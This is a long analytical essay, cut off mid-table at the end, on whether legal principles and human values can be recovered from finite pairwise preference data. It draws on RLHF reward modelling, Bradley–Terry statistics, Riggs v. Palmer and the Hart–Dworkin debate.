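# Can Legal Principles and Other Complex Human Values Be Inferred from a Finite Set of Preferences?

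## The claim, the data it rests on, and what a legal principle is

Developers of conversational AI systems train them partly on human judgments. A person reads a request and two candidate responses, and marks the response that seems better. Developers hope that training on many such judgments will produce a system that behaves as people would want, including in conversations that nobody has judged. This practice depends on the inference that, because people's choices reflect their values, a learner that sees enough of those choices should be able to infer the values.

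Whether the inference is sound is partly a statistical question, because every collection of choices is finite and more than one set of values can produce the same choices. It is also an old legal question, because courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States treat earlier decisions as authority for later ones, and lawyers have long argued over how far a finite set of decisions determines the outcome of a case that none of them covered.

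### The claim and its history

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), a group based mainly at the AI company DeepMind, made a very general version of this claim in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed training an AI agent in two steps. Developers would first fit a reward model, which learns from a user's feedback to score behaviour with a single number, and then train the agent to behave in ways that score highly. The paper describes this approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", and says that it also doesn't depend on what the user happens to prefer or on the surrounding law and society, as long as developers can supply enough feedback. Read literally, this means the same procedure would work for a utilitarian or a Kantian, or for a court in New York or Paris, and only the amount of feedback might differ.

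Leike and colleagues did not promise that their proposal would work. They considered only one agent and one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. But they did assume that a learner can pick up a user's intentions accurately enough. They reasoned that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning had already succeeded with concepts nobody can define crisply, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. They conceded that learned models often do badly on inputs unlike their training data, but did not think this contradicted the assumption.

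They also gave a short proof that if some set of behaviours avoids everything the user would object to, there is a reward function whose best-scoring behaviour falls inside that set. The result is true but rather weak, because it establishes only that a correct reward function exists. It leaves open whether any finite amount of feedback would lead a learner to that function rather than to one of the many others that agree with it on every case so far. "Feedback" also had a broader meaning in 2018 than it did later, covering demonstrations and numerical ratings as well as comparisons between two options.

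Five years later, when comparisons had become the standard material for training language models, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, examined the premises the field had taken from economics, psychology and control theory. They separated assumptions, which some theoretical literature states openly, from presumptions, which practitioners adopt out of working habit. One of their six presumptions is that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values. Others are that one model can represent many people by aggregating their preferences, that changes in people's preferences over time and context do no serious harm to the method, and that the only preferences in the finished model come from the data collected for the purpose. Their complaint was that developers relied on the premise about pairwise preferences without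 having argued for it, which does not show that the premise is false.

The ambition has changed since both texts were written. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook, that practitioners mostly use the method to improve a model's performance on particular skills, and spend less effort measuring how well the model matches particular values. But the data and methods remain in use. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that refers to events of 2026, Lambert says that essentially none of the axioms that would justify reducing preferences to one number are true of preference data. He also says that the link from the data to a finished model's behaviour is still largely unaudited, because companies keep the process closed.

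### From one comparison to a trained model

A preference dataset is a finite collection of records, each stating that somebody judged one response to a prompt better than another. A single judgment of this sort is a pairwise comparison. It usually comes with no reason attached and often with no way to abstain. An invented record on a legal question might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
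| Prompt | My cousin poisoned our grandfather, whose will leaves him the farm. Does he get it? |
| Chosen | No. Courts do not let a killer inherit from the person he killed. |
| Rejected | Yes. The will is valid, so the farm goes to him. |

The annotator may have made this choice because they knew the law, because they found the thought of the cousin on the farm revolting, or because an answer that mentions courts sounded better informed. The record is the same in each case. Real examples are often more trivial and no easier to interpret. In one of Lambert's, the annotator preferred an answer that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower to the bare answer "Paris", and a learner cannot infer from that record whether the annotator liked history, landmarks or length.

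Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such records to train a system in stages. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently. They gather prompts, have the model produce two or more responses to each, and pay annotators to judge them. The annotators generally follow detailed instructions, rarely seen by outsiders, about which qualities to favour. On some interfaces, they also rate how much better the winning response is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no tie in its early work, whereas the public leaderboard LMArena used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Most developers then discard the size of the preference and keep only which response won and which lost.

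Developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with its final layer altered so that it produces a single number, or score, for a given prompt and response instead of text. For each record, they adjust the copy's parameters to raise the winning response's score relative to the losing one's. The usual statistical basis is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Annotators don't supply these scores, which are whatever numbers best account for the wins and losses.

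In the last stage, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The reward model's scores are used in place of human judgments on text the annotators never saw. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they need the same kind of dataset.

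To check whether the reward model has learned the right thing, developers mostly set some records aside before training and count how often the model agrees with them afterwards. Lambert and colleagues cite studies from 2020 to 2022 in which reward models agreed with people roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the time. They add that such a figure is unlikely to reveal conflicts in the data caused by combining preferences across people or contexts.

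### What the literature means by values

If a learner is to recover values, it helps to know what researchers take values to be. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature to find out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started with four highly cited works on training from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two members of the team read each remaining paper and answered thirteen questions about it.

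By their count, 79 per cent of the papers neither define nor describe values, yet 90 per cent treat values as measurable. Most (82 per cent) use preferences as a proxy for values, and only 9 per cent treat principles as the basis of values.

All four of the starting papers concern learning from human feedback, so a sample drawn from their citations was likely to favour papers that treat values as preferences. The 82 per cent describes this line of research and may not describe everyone who writes about machines and values. The 79 per cent is less reliable than the 82, because the readers agreed only 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values at all, compared with 85.5 per cent on whether it takes values to be preferences or principles. Agreement on definitions looks weak after correcting for chance. The average Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.22 for that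 question and 0.47 for preferences or principles.

Researchers sometimes have a reason for not discussing values. "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback", a widely cited paper in the set, states that it aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's own labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general. A researcher who believes that choices reveal values also has no need to define values first, and would expect the data to supply them. Substituting preferences for values is harmless if values can be inferred from choices. The survey documents how widely the field makes this substitution, but it cannot by itself show whether the substitution is a mistake.

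### Rules, principles and a poisoned grandfather

Legal philosophers have spent decades on the difference between two kinds of norm, and their work gives a more exact idea of what a learner might miss. A legal rule decides a case outright when the facts meet its conditions. For example, a rule might say that anyone who drives faster than 55 miles an hour must pay a $200 fine. A legal principle counts for or against a decision with some weight, and other principles can outweigh it. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced this form of the distinction in *The Model of Rules* (1967), using a New York inheritance dispute, *Riggs v. Palmer*.

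Francis Palmer, a farmer, made a will in 1880 that left small legacies to two of his daughters and the rest of his estate to his grandson Elmer, who was to support his own mother out of it. In 1882 Elmer, aged sixteen, poisoned his grandfather, knowing what the will contained and fearing that he would change it. The daughters sued to keep Elmer from inheriting, and New York's highest court ruled for them in 1889. In the majority opinion, which the New York Courts have put online, Judge Robert Earl conceded that the statutes on wills, read literally, "give this property to the murderer". He gave two reasons for not reading them that way. The first was that the legislature could never have intended such a result. He compared the case to a law of Bologna against drawing blood in the streets, which was held not to apply to a barber who opened a vein there. The second was that fundamental maxims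 of the common law control the effect of both statutes and contracts, including the maxims that nobody may profit from his own wrong or acquire property by his own crime.

Judge John Gray dissented. The legislature had laid down the exact ways a person could revoke a will, and murder by a beneficiary was not one of them. He wrote that he would not hesitate to accept views "which commend themselves to the conscience" if considerations of equity could affect the question, but he thought "rigid rules of law" bound the court.

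Dworkin drew from the case an account of how principles work, which Berman (2021) describes in *Dworkin versus Hart Revisited*. When two rules appear to conflict, one of them must contain an exception or be invalid. Two principles can conflict and both stay in force, so the one that loses can still carry weight in later cases. Waldron (2025) points out in *Back to Principles* that *Riggs* involved a principle on each side. The maxim against profiting from wrongdoing favoured the daughters, while the principle that courts should give effect to legislation according to its terms, for the sake of predictability and security, favoured Elmer. Waldron adds that the case would have been easy without the maxim. The majority judged the maxim weightier in the circumstances, and Gray judged it lighter.

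A principle also has no official wording, so it is unclear whether the maxim concerns crime, fraud, or any wrong. Waldron notes that legislatures trying to turn it into a statute have had difficulty with cases such as a woman convicted of a lesser degree of homicide after domestic violence, or a claim to a share of matrimonial property rather than a gift under a will. *Riggs* alone does not settle these questions, and lawyers disagree about whether any number of past decisions would.

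Dworkin was arguing against the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. On Hart's theory, a norm belongs to the law either because officials accept it or because it meets the test set by an accepted rule, such as the rule that judges recognise whatever the legislature enacts. Dworkin replied that judges treat principles as binding even though no test identifies all and only the principles that count as law. The dispute continues. Joseph Raz and Philip Soper objected that rules, too, can conflict and vary in importance. Hart answered Dworkin in a Postscript to his main book, published in 1994 from a manuscript left unfinished at his death (Stavropoulos 2017). According to course notes from Pomona College, Dworkin treated rules and principles as different in kind, while Hart treated the difference as more a matter of degree. Timothy Endicott, in *Are there any rules?*, disputes Dworkin's reading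 of *Riggs* and defends the view that law is a system of rules, though people may disagree deeply about what the rules require.

The question of recovery depends little on who wins this debate. Berman reports that most of Hart's followers accept that rules and principles differ somewhat, even where they think Dworkin overstated the difference. If any legal norms work by weight, a learner who wants to decide as a court does must find out both which considerations there are and how much each one weighs.

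### Cases that nobody has settled

Hart's own account of hard cases begins with ordinary words. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car counts as one. In an earlier passage, reproduced on Harvard's *Legal Theory* site, Hart says a general term has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". In the book he calls this feature open texture. Someone applying the rule to a debatable case can ask whether it resembles the clear cases closely enough in relevant respects, and can give good reasons for the answer, but the answer is still "in effect a choice". Hart thought judges have discretion in such cases, and he kept that view in the Postscript.

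Hart thought that better drafting would not solve the problem, because part of the problem is that the lawmakers' aim is itself indeterminate. Those who banned vehicles from the park had cars and buses in mind, and decided that quiet was worth excluding them. They never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children with electric toy cars, so their aim doesn't settle that case until the question comes up.

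This is awkward for anyone who hopes to infer values from choices. The word "recover" suggests that the learner only has to find an answer that already exists. Dworkin rejected the idea that judges in cases like *Riggs* step outside the law and choose freely. He would say that the principles already bear on the new case, so a learner who gets it wrong has missed something. On Hart's view, there may be no existing answer to miss, and a learner that returns a confident verdict on the toy car has made a decision that nobody delegated to it. A test that compares the learner's verdict with a judge's later decision would count a disagreement as an error whichever view is right, but it would clearly be an error only on Dworkin's view.

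Hart gives another example, which is closer to a preference dataset than the one about the park. A father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to watch, because this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, how slowly he takes the hat off, or whether he puts it under the seat. He manages because he already knows a good deal about churches and about what adults care about. A stated rule ("every man must take off his hat") removes most of these doubts, but Hart's larger point was that stated rules run into doubtful cases too.

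### Why law is a good test, and what would count as recovery

Courts provide evidence that preference datasets lack. They record decisions together with the facts and often publish their reasons, so a researcher can compare the considerations a learner relied on with those the judges gave. Judges have also trained for years in giving reasons and challenging other people's, which makes their decisions less likely to reflect haste or a liking for long answers. Some legal rules are precise enough that an experimenter can generate cases from a known rule and see which parts of it a learner missed.

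The fit is not perfect. A judgment is different from a preference. Gray, dissenting in *Riggs*, voted for Elmer although his conscience inclined towards the daughters. An annotator who only marks the "better" answer might be reporting a judgment or a preference. A judge can also give more than one reason for an outcome. Earl gave two, the legislature's presumed intention and the common-law maxim, and either would have been enough.

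That doubling makes *Riggs* useful for separating three things that people may mean when they say a learner has recovered a principle. The weakest is held-out prediction, which means predicting unseen choices from the same source as the training data. The usual test of a reward model measures only this. A learner might be trained on many disputes in which an heir has murdered the person who made the will, all decided as *Riggs* was. It might learn that nobody may profit from a wrong. It might instead learn only that murderers cannot inherit under wills, or even that daughters win against grandsons, if the disputes in the data happened to be between them. Each of these hypotheses could predict further cases from the same source very well.

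Transfer is a stricter test because it requires the right verdict in kinds of cases the data did not contain. Suppose a man takes out a policy on another man's life, murders him, and claims the money. The narrow hypothesis covers only wills, so it gives no verdict here. The maxim against profiting from wrongdoing implies that he should not be paid, which is the answer the US Supreme Court gave in a decision Earl cites. Other new cases are harder to score because courts disagree about them. A North Carolina court had allowed a widow her dower, the share of a husband's estate that the law reserves for his wife, although she had been an accessory to his murder. Earl refused to follow that decision, so the same verdict from a learner could be right in North Carolina and wrong in New York.

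The strongest sense is recovery of the rationale, the rule or weighing of reasons that justifies a decision. A learner recovers the rationale when it decides for the same reasons as the people whose choices went into the data. Those people need not have been able to put their reasons into words. Waldron quotes the historian Fritz Schulz, who thought that the Roman jurists were often unaware of their own principles but that the principles must still be present in the results of their work. But two learners could reach the same verdict in every case anyone has thought to test, even if one weighs the maxim against the authority of statutes and the other decides by what the legislature would have wanted.

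The answer to the title question may therefore be yes in one sense and no in another, and a learner can do better in the strongest sense while doing worse in the weakest. Annotators make slips and have habits, so a learner that decides for exactly the right reasons can predict their actual choices less well than one that has also copied the slips. Which sense is needed depends on the use. A litigant who has lost a farm is likely to care about the reasons as well as the outcome. Leike and colleagues defined a solution to the alignment problem as an agent that behaves in accordance with the user's intentions. Their claim requires transfer, since the trained agent will meet situations outside the feedback, but it does not strictly require the agent to act for the user's reasons.

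## What fitting a score to comparisons recovers

Developers usually turn wins and losses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, it says:

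P(y preferred to y′ given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Two responses with equal scores should each win 50 per cent of the time. A response that scores one point higher should win 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88 per cent.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the scores predict the records badly. For a record in which y⁺ beat y⁻, the loss is:

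−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the winner scores two points more than the loser, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points less, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the scores much more. Some papers misprint the formula. The version in Lambert and colleagues swaps the winning and losing scores, so a model trained with that formula would learn to give the losers higher scores.

Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction. If the answer that disinherits the poisoner scores 3 and the answer that gives him the farm scores 1, scores of 103 and 101 would fit equally well. The number added can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, proves this and shows that such shifts leave the best achievable language model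 unchanged, so they do no harm in training. But they mean that a high score shows only that a response is likely to be preferred to lower-scoring responses to the same prompt, which can be true even if all of them get the law wrong.

### When scores can match the choices

Much of the statistical work on this model assumes that true scores exist and asks how quickly a learner can find them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records instead. Imagine an unlimited supply of records from the same source as the dataset, and let P(x, y, y′) be the proportion in which y beat y′ on prompt x. Their central object, the conditional preference distribution, is the rate at which y wins when annotators compare the two:

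ω(y over y′ given x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

This rate involves no assumption about why anyone chose as they did. It combines disagreement among raters with each rater's own inconsistency, which can be considerable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated earlier comparisons after three days, with their first choices hidden. They preferred the same response again 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6 per cent of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some participants may have switched to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than to the other response. Still, even one person's preference between two texts seems better described as a rate than as a fixed verdict.

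Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores can reproduce the rates exactly if and only if each response has a positive number h(x, y) such that the odds of y beating y′ are always h(x, y) divided by h(x, y′). The score is then the logarithm of h. The value of h for a response therefore cannot depend on which response it is compared with.

This is a demanding condition. Suppose annotators choose answer A over B 80 per cent of the time, and B over C 80 per cent of the time. Each rate is odds of 4 to 1, and under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so annotators should choose A over C at odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent of the time. But they might choose A over C only 60 per cent of the time. This could happen if A and B differ in one obvious respect, and so do B and C, while A and C differ in so many ways that people find them hard to weigh up. The majority preferences are still consistent,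 with A above B, B above C and A above C, but no three scores produce rates of 80, 80 and 60. Collecting more comparisons would not solve this, because it would only measure the same rates more precisely.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the same condition as a test for any number of responses. The logarithms of the odds around any loop of compared responses must add up to zero. For the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the total is 1.39 + 1.39 − 0.41, or about 2.37.

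Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to collect data that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, which is to draw the winning and losing responses to each prompt independently from two separate sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the winning source is to produce it than the losing source is. A developer could do this by pairing text from a "good" generator with text from a "bad" one, but the score would then measure which generator probably wrote the text. It would reflect human values only to the extent that the developer had chosen the generators well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a learner has found anybody's values.

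However, they warn that the model may fit a dataset badly if someone produced each winner by editing the loser. Such editing is a reason to suspect a poor fit but doesn't prove one, because rates can satisfy the condition even when winners and losers are not independent.

### The closest fit when no scores match

Developers fit the model whether or not the condition holds. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the loss still finds the scores whose predicted rates are closest to the true ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true rate p and a predicted rate q, the KL divergence is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It measures how much worse predictions are, on average, when they use q instead of p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Mathematicians call the result a projection because it replaces the true rates with the nearest ones that the model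 can express. The fit weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so a pair that nobody compared has no weight.

The 80, 80, 60 example shows how much the weighting matters. The last two columns follow from the equations Pukdee and colleagues derive for the best fit.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Best fit if all pairs are equally common | Best fit if A–C is a tenth as common as the others |
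|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| B over C | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| A over C | 60% | 76% | 92% |

When all pairs are equally common, every prediction is wrong by 16 percentage points, but the fit preserves each answer's overall win rate. A, for example, wins 70 per cent of its comparisons in both the data and the fit. When A and C are rarely compared, the prediction for that pair rises from 76 to 92 per cent, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

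The fitted scores preserve the ranking in that example, but Xing constructs one in which they don't. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose A over B, 60 per cent choose A over C, and 88 per cent choose B over C. A wins both of its comparisons, but if all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores put B first. B's large win over C means that annotators choose it in 64 per cent of its comparisons, against 60 per cent for A. A system trained on these scores would favour B over A, even though most annotators chose A when comparing the two. Xing derives such patterns from uneven attention, since annotators may easily notice a flaw in one comparison and miss it in another.

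Real votes depart from the model too, though perhaps not by much. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena, where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. The part of the pattern that no scores can represent made up 4.2 per cent of the total, whereas chance alone would have produced about 2.5 per cent on average if the Bradley–Terry model were true. The excess is statistically clear, but it worsens prediction by only about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for noise (a fair coin toss carries one bit). Xing notes that pooling many visitors and prompts could itself have caused the excess. Each score also describes a whole chatbot, averaged over many prompts, so the result is little evidence of how well the model fits choices between individual responses.

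More data can't correct the error that comes from using a wrong model. Pukdee and colleagues showed this with artificial data whose true choice rates they knew. They started with rates that fit the model exactly, then made a second set by altering those rates in cycles of three responses so that the best-fitting scores stayed the same. As they increased the training data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores moved close to the best-fitting ones in both cases. The average error in predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original rates and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered ones. No set of scores could remove all of the remaining error for the altered rates.

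### How many comparisons are enough

Even if the model is right, a finite dataset limits how precisely preferences can be estimated. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the share of annotators who would choose A over B on a single prompt, to within 5 percentage points and with 95 per cent confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share observed in n independent labels differs from the true share by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting both t and this bound to 0.05 gives n = ln(40) / 0.005, or about 740 labels.

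The inequality gives a conservative figure, and the usual normal approximation gives about 385 in the worst case. Preference datasets have far fewer annotators per comparison than either number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports three to five per comparison for its openly released dataset. If 60 per cent of all annotators would favour A, a majority of five chosen at random will favour B nearly a third of the time.

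A learner therefore has to treat a label on one pair as evidence about others. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) observes that a model that gives every pair its own free rate, without some assumption of transitivity, has no basis for predicting pairs missing from the data. The Bradley–Terry model makes such an assumption, so within a prompt, labels on A–B and B–C count as evidence about A–C. This doesn't help across prompts, because annotators never compare an answer about wills with an answer about insurance.

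The network that computes the scores links the prompts. Training it on the record about the poisoned grandfather also changes its scores for answers about murder and life insurance. How those scores change depends on which features of the text the network represents, which in turn depends on its design and earlier training. The choice of model class, the set of score functions the learner can adopt, is therefore a substantive assumption about which cases are alike.

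A learner can assume less than the Bradley–Terry model does without needing far more data. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied a broader class of models, which assume only that if A ranks above B, A beats any third option at least as often as B does. They proved that the error in the estimated rates can shrink as fast as it does under the standard models, although the best estimator is harder to compute. The 80, 80, 60 annotators violate even this weaker assumption, because A beats C less often than B does.

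Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that determine how much data a learner needs. One is the margin, the gap between the true scores of two responses. A learner ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide.

The other is connectivity, which depends on the training pairs, the model class and the test responses. For any two score functions in the class, we can divide their squared disagreement over the training pairs by their squared disagreement over the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. When it is close to zero, two score functions can almost agree on the training pairs and still score the test responses very differently.

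An invented example shows how connectivity can fall to zero. Suppose a simple reward model adds one weight if an answer refuses the killer his inheritance and another if it mentions courts. In every training record, the winning answer does both and the losing answer does neither, so the records determine only the sum of the two weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, gives the general rule that comparisons can identify only those aspects of a model that affect differences between scores. The records here can't determine whether an answer that mentions courts but gives the killer the farm scores higher than one that refuses him without mentioning courts, and adding more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

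Pukdee and colleagues bound the average squared error in the estimated gaps, assuming the true score belongs to the model class. The bound grows with the complexity of the class, shrinks as the dataset grows, and is inversely proportional to connectivity. Its sampling term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so if connectivity halves, it can take about four times as much data to compensate. The bound is for the worst case, so a learner may do better in practice.

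Their simulations used sixteen items with a known score, and the results mostly agreed with the theory. Spacing the true scores evenly without changing the ranking raised accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. Connectivity fell when the losing responses drawn were far too easy or far too hard to beat, and accuracy was poor where connectivity was low. However, high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and raising it did not help when margins were very small.

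They then trained reward models on real data, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

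SHP had the smallest margins but did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose comparisons lean towards safety. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity with the test. Four datasets are weak evidence for that explanation, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. The correct answers in the test also came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model's scores and only indirectly with people.

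### Choice rates, principles and useful scores

If some score function in the model class matches the annotators' choice rates, then with enough data the fit will converge on those rates for the pairs that the source supplies. This is a sound basis for predicting choices on held-out pairs from the same source. The theory gives no such assurance for kinds of case outside the data, where predictions depend on how the model class extends the scores.

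A score gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, which can be quite different from the weight of the principle at stake. Suppose there are three answers to the question about the poisoned grandfather. One is correct and well spelt, one is correct but full of spelling mistakes, and one is well spelt but gives the cousin the farm. Annotators might choose the first over each of the others 94 per cent of the time. The score gap would be about 2.8 in both cases, as though bad spelling mattered as much as letting a murderer inherit. The Bradley–Terry model would then predict that annotators split evenly between the misspelt correct answer and the well-spelt wrong one. A developer who collected that comparison would probably find that they don't, but without it nothing in the data contradicts the prediction.

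A single score also hides the considerations that were outweighed. In *Riggs*, the principle that courts should apply statutes as written favoured Elmer but was outweighed. Suppose a reward model scores the answer favouring the daughters 2.8 points higher in a similar dispute. The maxim against profiting from wrongdoing might have added 3 points and the statute subtracted 0.2, or the maxim might have added 10 and the statute subtracted 7.2. Both accounts fit this dispute, but they would lead to opposite verdicts in a later one that engaged the maxim only half as strongly.

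Many practitioners would reply that they never needed a true description of anyone's values. Lambert and colleagues use the term "reward model" to mean a target for optimisation "rather than an accurate representation of human values". They report that developers judge a reward model by how well it serves its task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the family of models that supplied the test answers above, calls the Bradley–Terry model a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that are partly intransitive. Its developers also correct or give less weight to comparisons that form cycles at odds with a trusted reward model. This makes the data more consistent, but if some of the cycles reflected what people preferred, it also removes evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

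Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the defence mathematically. A reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any transformation of the true score that preserves their order is enough.

There is good evidence that a false model can still predict well. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and about 1.5 million human votes on chatbots, and rejected it on all eight. Yet on six of them, simple chess-style ratings, which keep one score per player, predicted the next result better than flexible methods that allow for cycles. Flexible methods can fit the truth more closely, but they need more data to learn their extra parameters. The clearest exception was the card game Hearthstone, where the data covered only 27 types of deck with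 thousands of games each. Preference datasets are usually sparse, with a handful of labels per pair, and simple scores do best on sparse data.

The defence holds if developers only use the scores to pick the best of several responses, since that requires only a correct ranking. But in RLHF they usually also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, so the sizes of the score gaps affect what it learns. The ranking can also be wrong, as Xing's example shows, and Tang and colleagues warn that simple ratings can put players in the wrong order when some pairings are much more common than others.

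A developer who defends the score as only a useful target can't also cite its fit to the comparisons as evidence that the system has learned the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Showing that would require testing whether the system applies the principle to other kinds of case, such as the murderer's claim on the insurance policy.

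## What one person's choices leave undetermined

Some of the mismatch between scores and choices arises because annotators disagree. But even if every record came from one person with stable values who would answer any number of questions, a learner would still have to infer her values from her choices. She may have followed a norm that depends on what else was available. She may care about the overall pattern of decisions, which no single comparison shows her. Or she may have made a mistake.

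### Choices that depend on the menu

Economists often test whether a person's choices are consistent by comparing what they pick from different menus of options. One standard requirement is that someone who picks x when y is available should not pick y from a larger menu that still includes x. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

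His example is a dinner guest who would like the last apple in a fruit basket but takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. This switch from nothing to an apple breaks the requirement, even though her values are the same in both cases and her behaviour is sensible.

Scoring each option without regard to the other options available misrepresents her preferences. Suppose a learner sees her choose once between a red apple and nothing, and once between a green apple and nothing. Each apple is the last in the basket, so she politely takes nothing both times. Any scores that fit these records rank "nothing" above both apples. The scores wrongly predict that she will also take nothing when both apples are in the basket, and an assistant that relied on them might clear the fruit away. The learner has mistaken good manners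 for a dislike of apples, and more records of the same kind would only make it more confident. Preference datasets have a similar form, since annotators usually choose between two responses, while the trained model can choose among all the responses it can write.

The obvious reply is to tell the learner which options were on the menu. If the prompt states how many apples are left, the same act can get a different score when it takes the last apple. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) generalize this reply in *Social Norms and Rationality of Choice*. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from that menu. They then ask whether a single preference relation can account for the choices among the options that aren't forbidden. Once "don't take the last apple" is on the list, the guest's choices fit an ordinary ranking that puts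 taking an apple above taking nothing.

However, Bossert and Suzumura take the list of norms as given. If the learner could write the list itself, it could claim that a norm forbade every option the person did not choose. Any choices would then fit, even if the learner assumed she was indifferent between all things. So their reply preserves the idea of consistent preference but does not refute Sen's point, because the norms must still come from outside the record of choices.

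Judge Gray dissented in *Riggs* because, in Bossert and Suzumura's terms, he thought the statute on wills forbade a judgment for the daughters. His vote is therefore no evidence that he thought Elmer deserved the farm. We know this from his written opinion, but a learner that had only his vote could easily get his moral views backwards.

### Caring about the whole pattern of decisions

A person's choice in one case can depend as much on what is decided in other cases as on the other options available in this one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) considers a person helping to design an automated decision rule, such as one for allocating kidneys. A decision rule assigns an outcome to every possible case. In the paper's model, the person has several priorities, each of which ranks whole rules and has a certain weight. Some priorities can be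 applied case by case. For example, someone who wants the rule to save as many people as possible can look at one emergency and say which group it should rescue. Proportionality, the wish that each group should receive a certain share of the benefits or harms, can't be applied this way because a single case has no shares to compare.

In a local comparison, a person chooses which of two outcomes a rule should give in one case. To find what a priority implies for that choice, Flanigan and Si compare two rules that differ only in that case and measure how much better one serves the priority. They call a priority perfectly separable if this difference is the same whatever outcomes the two rules share in the other cases. They prove that the usual score-based models, including Bradley–Terry, are equivalent to a special case of their model in which every priority is perfectly separable and the person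 is never undecided.

Equal treatment is not separable. In Flanigan and Si's definition, it requires corresponding outcomes in pairs of cases that differ only in something like the race of the people involved. Lawyers will recognise a form of the old demand that courts treat like cases alike. Imagine two offenders with the same record and the same offence but of different races, and suppose a rule scores 1 for equal treatment if it gives them the same sentence and 0 if it doesn't:

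| | Second offender fined | Second offender jailed |
|---|---|---|
| First offender fined | 1 | 0 |
| First offender jailed | 0 | 1 |

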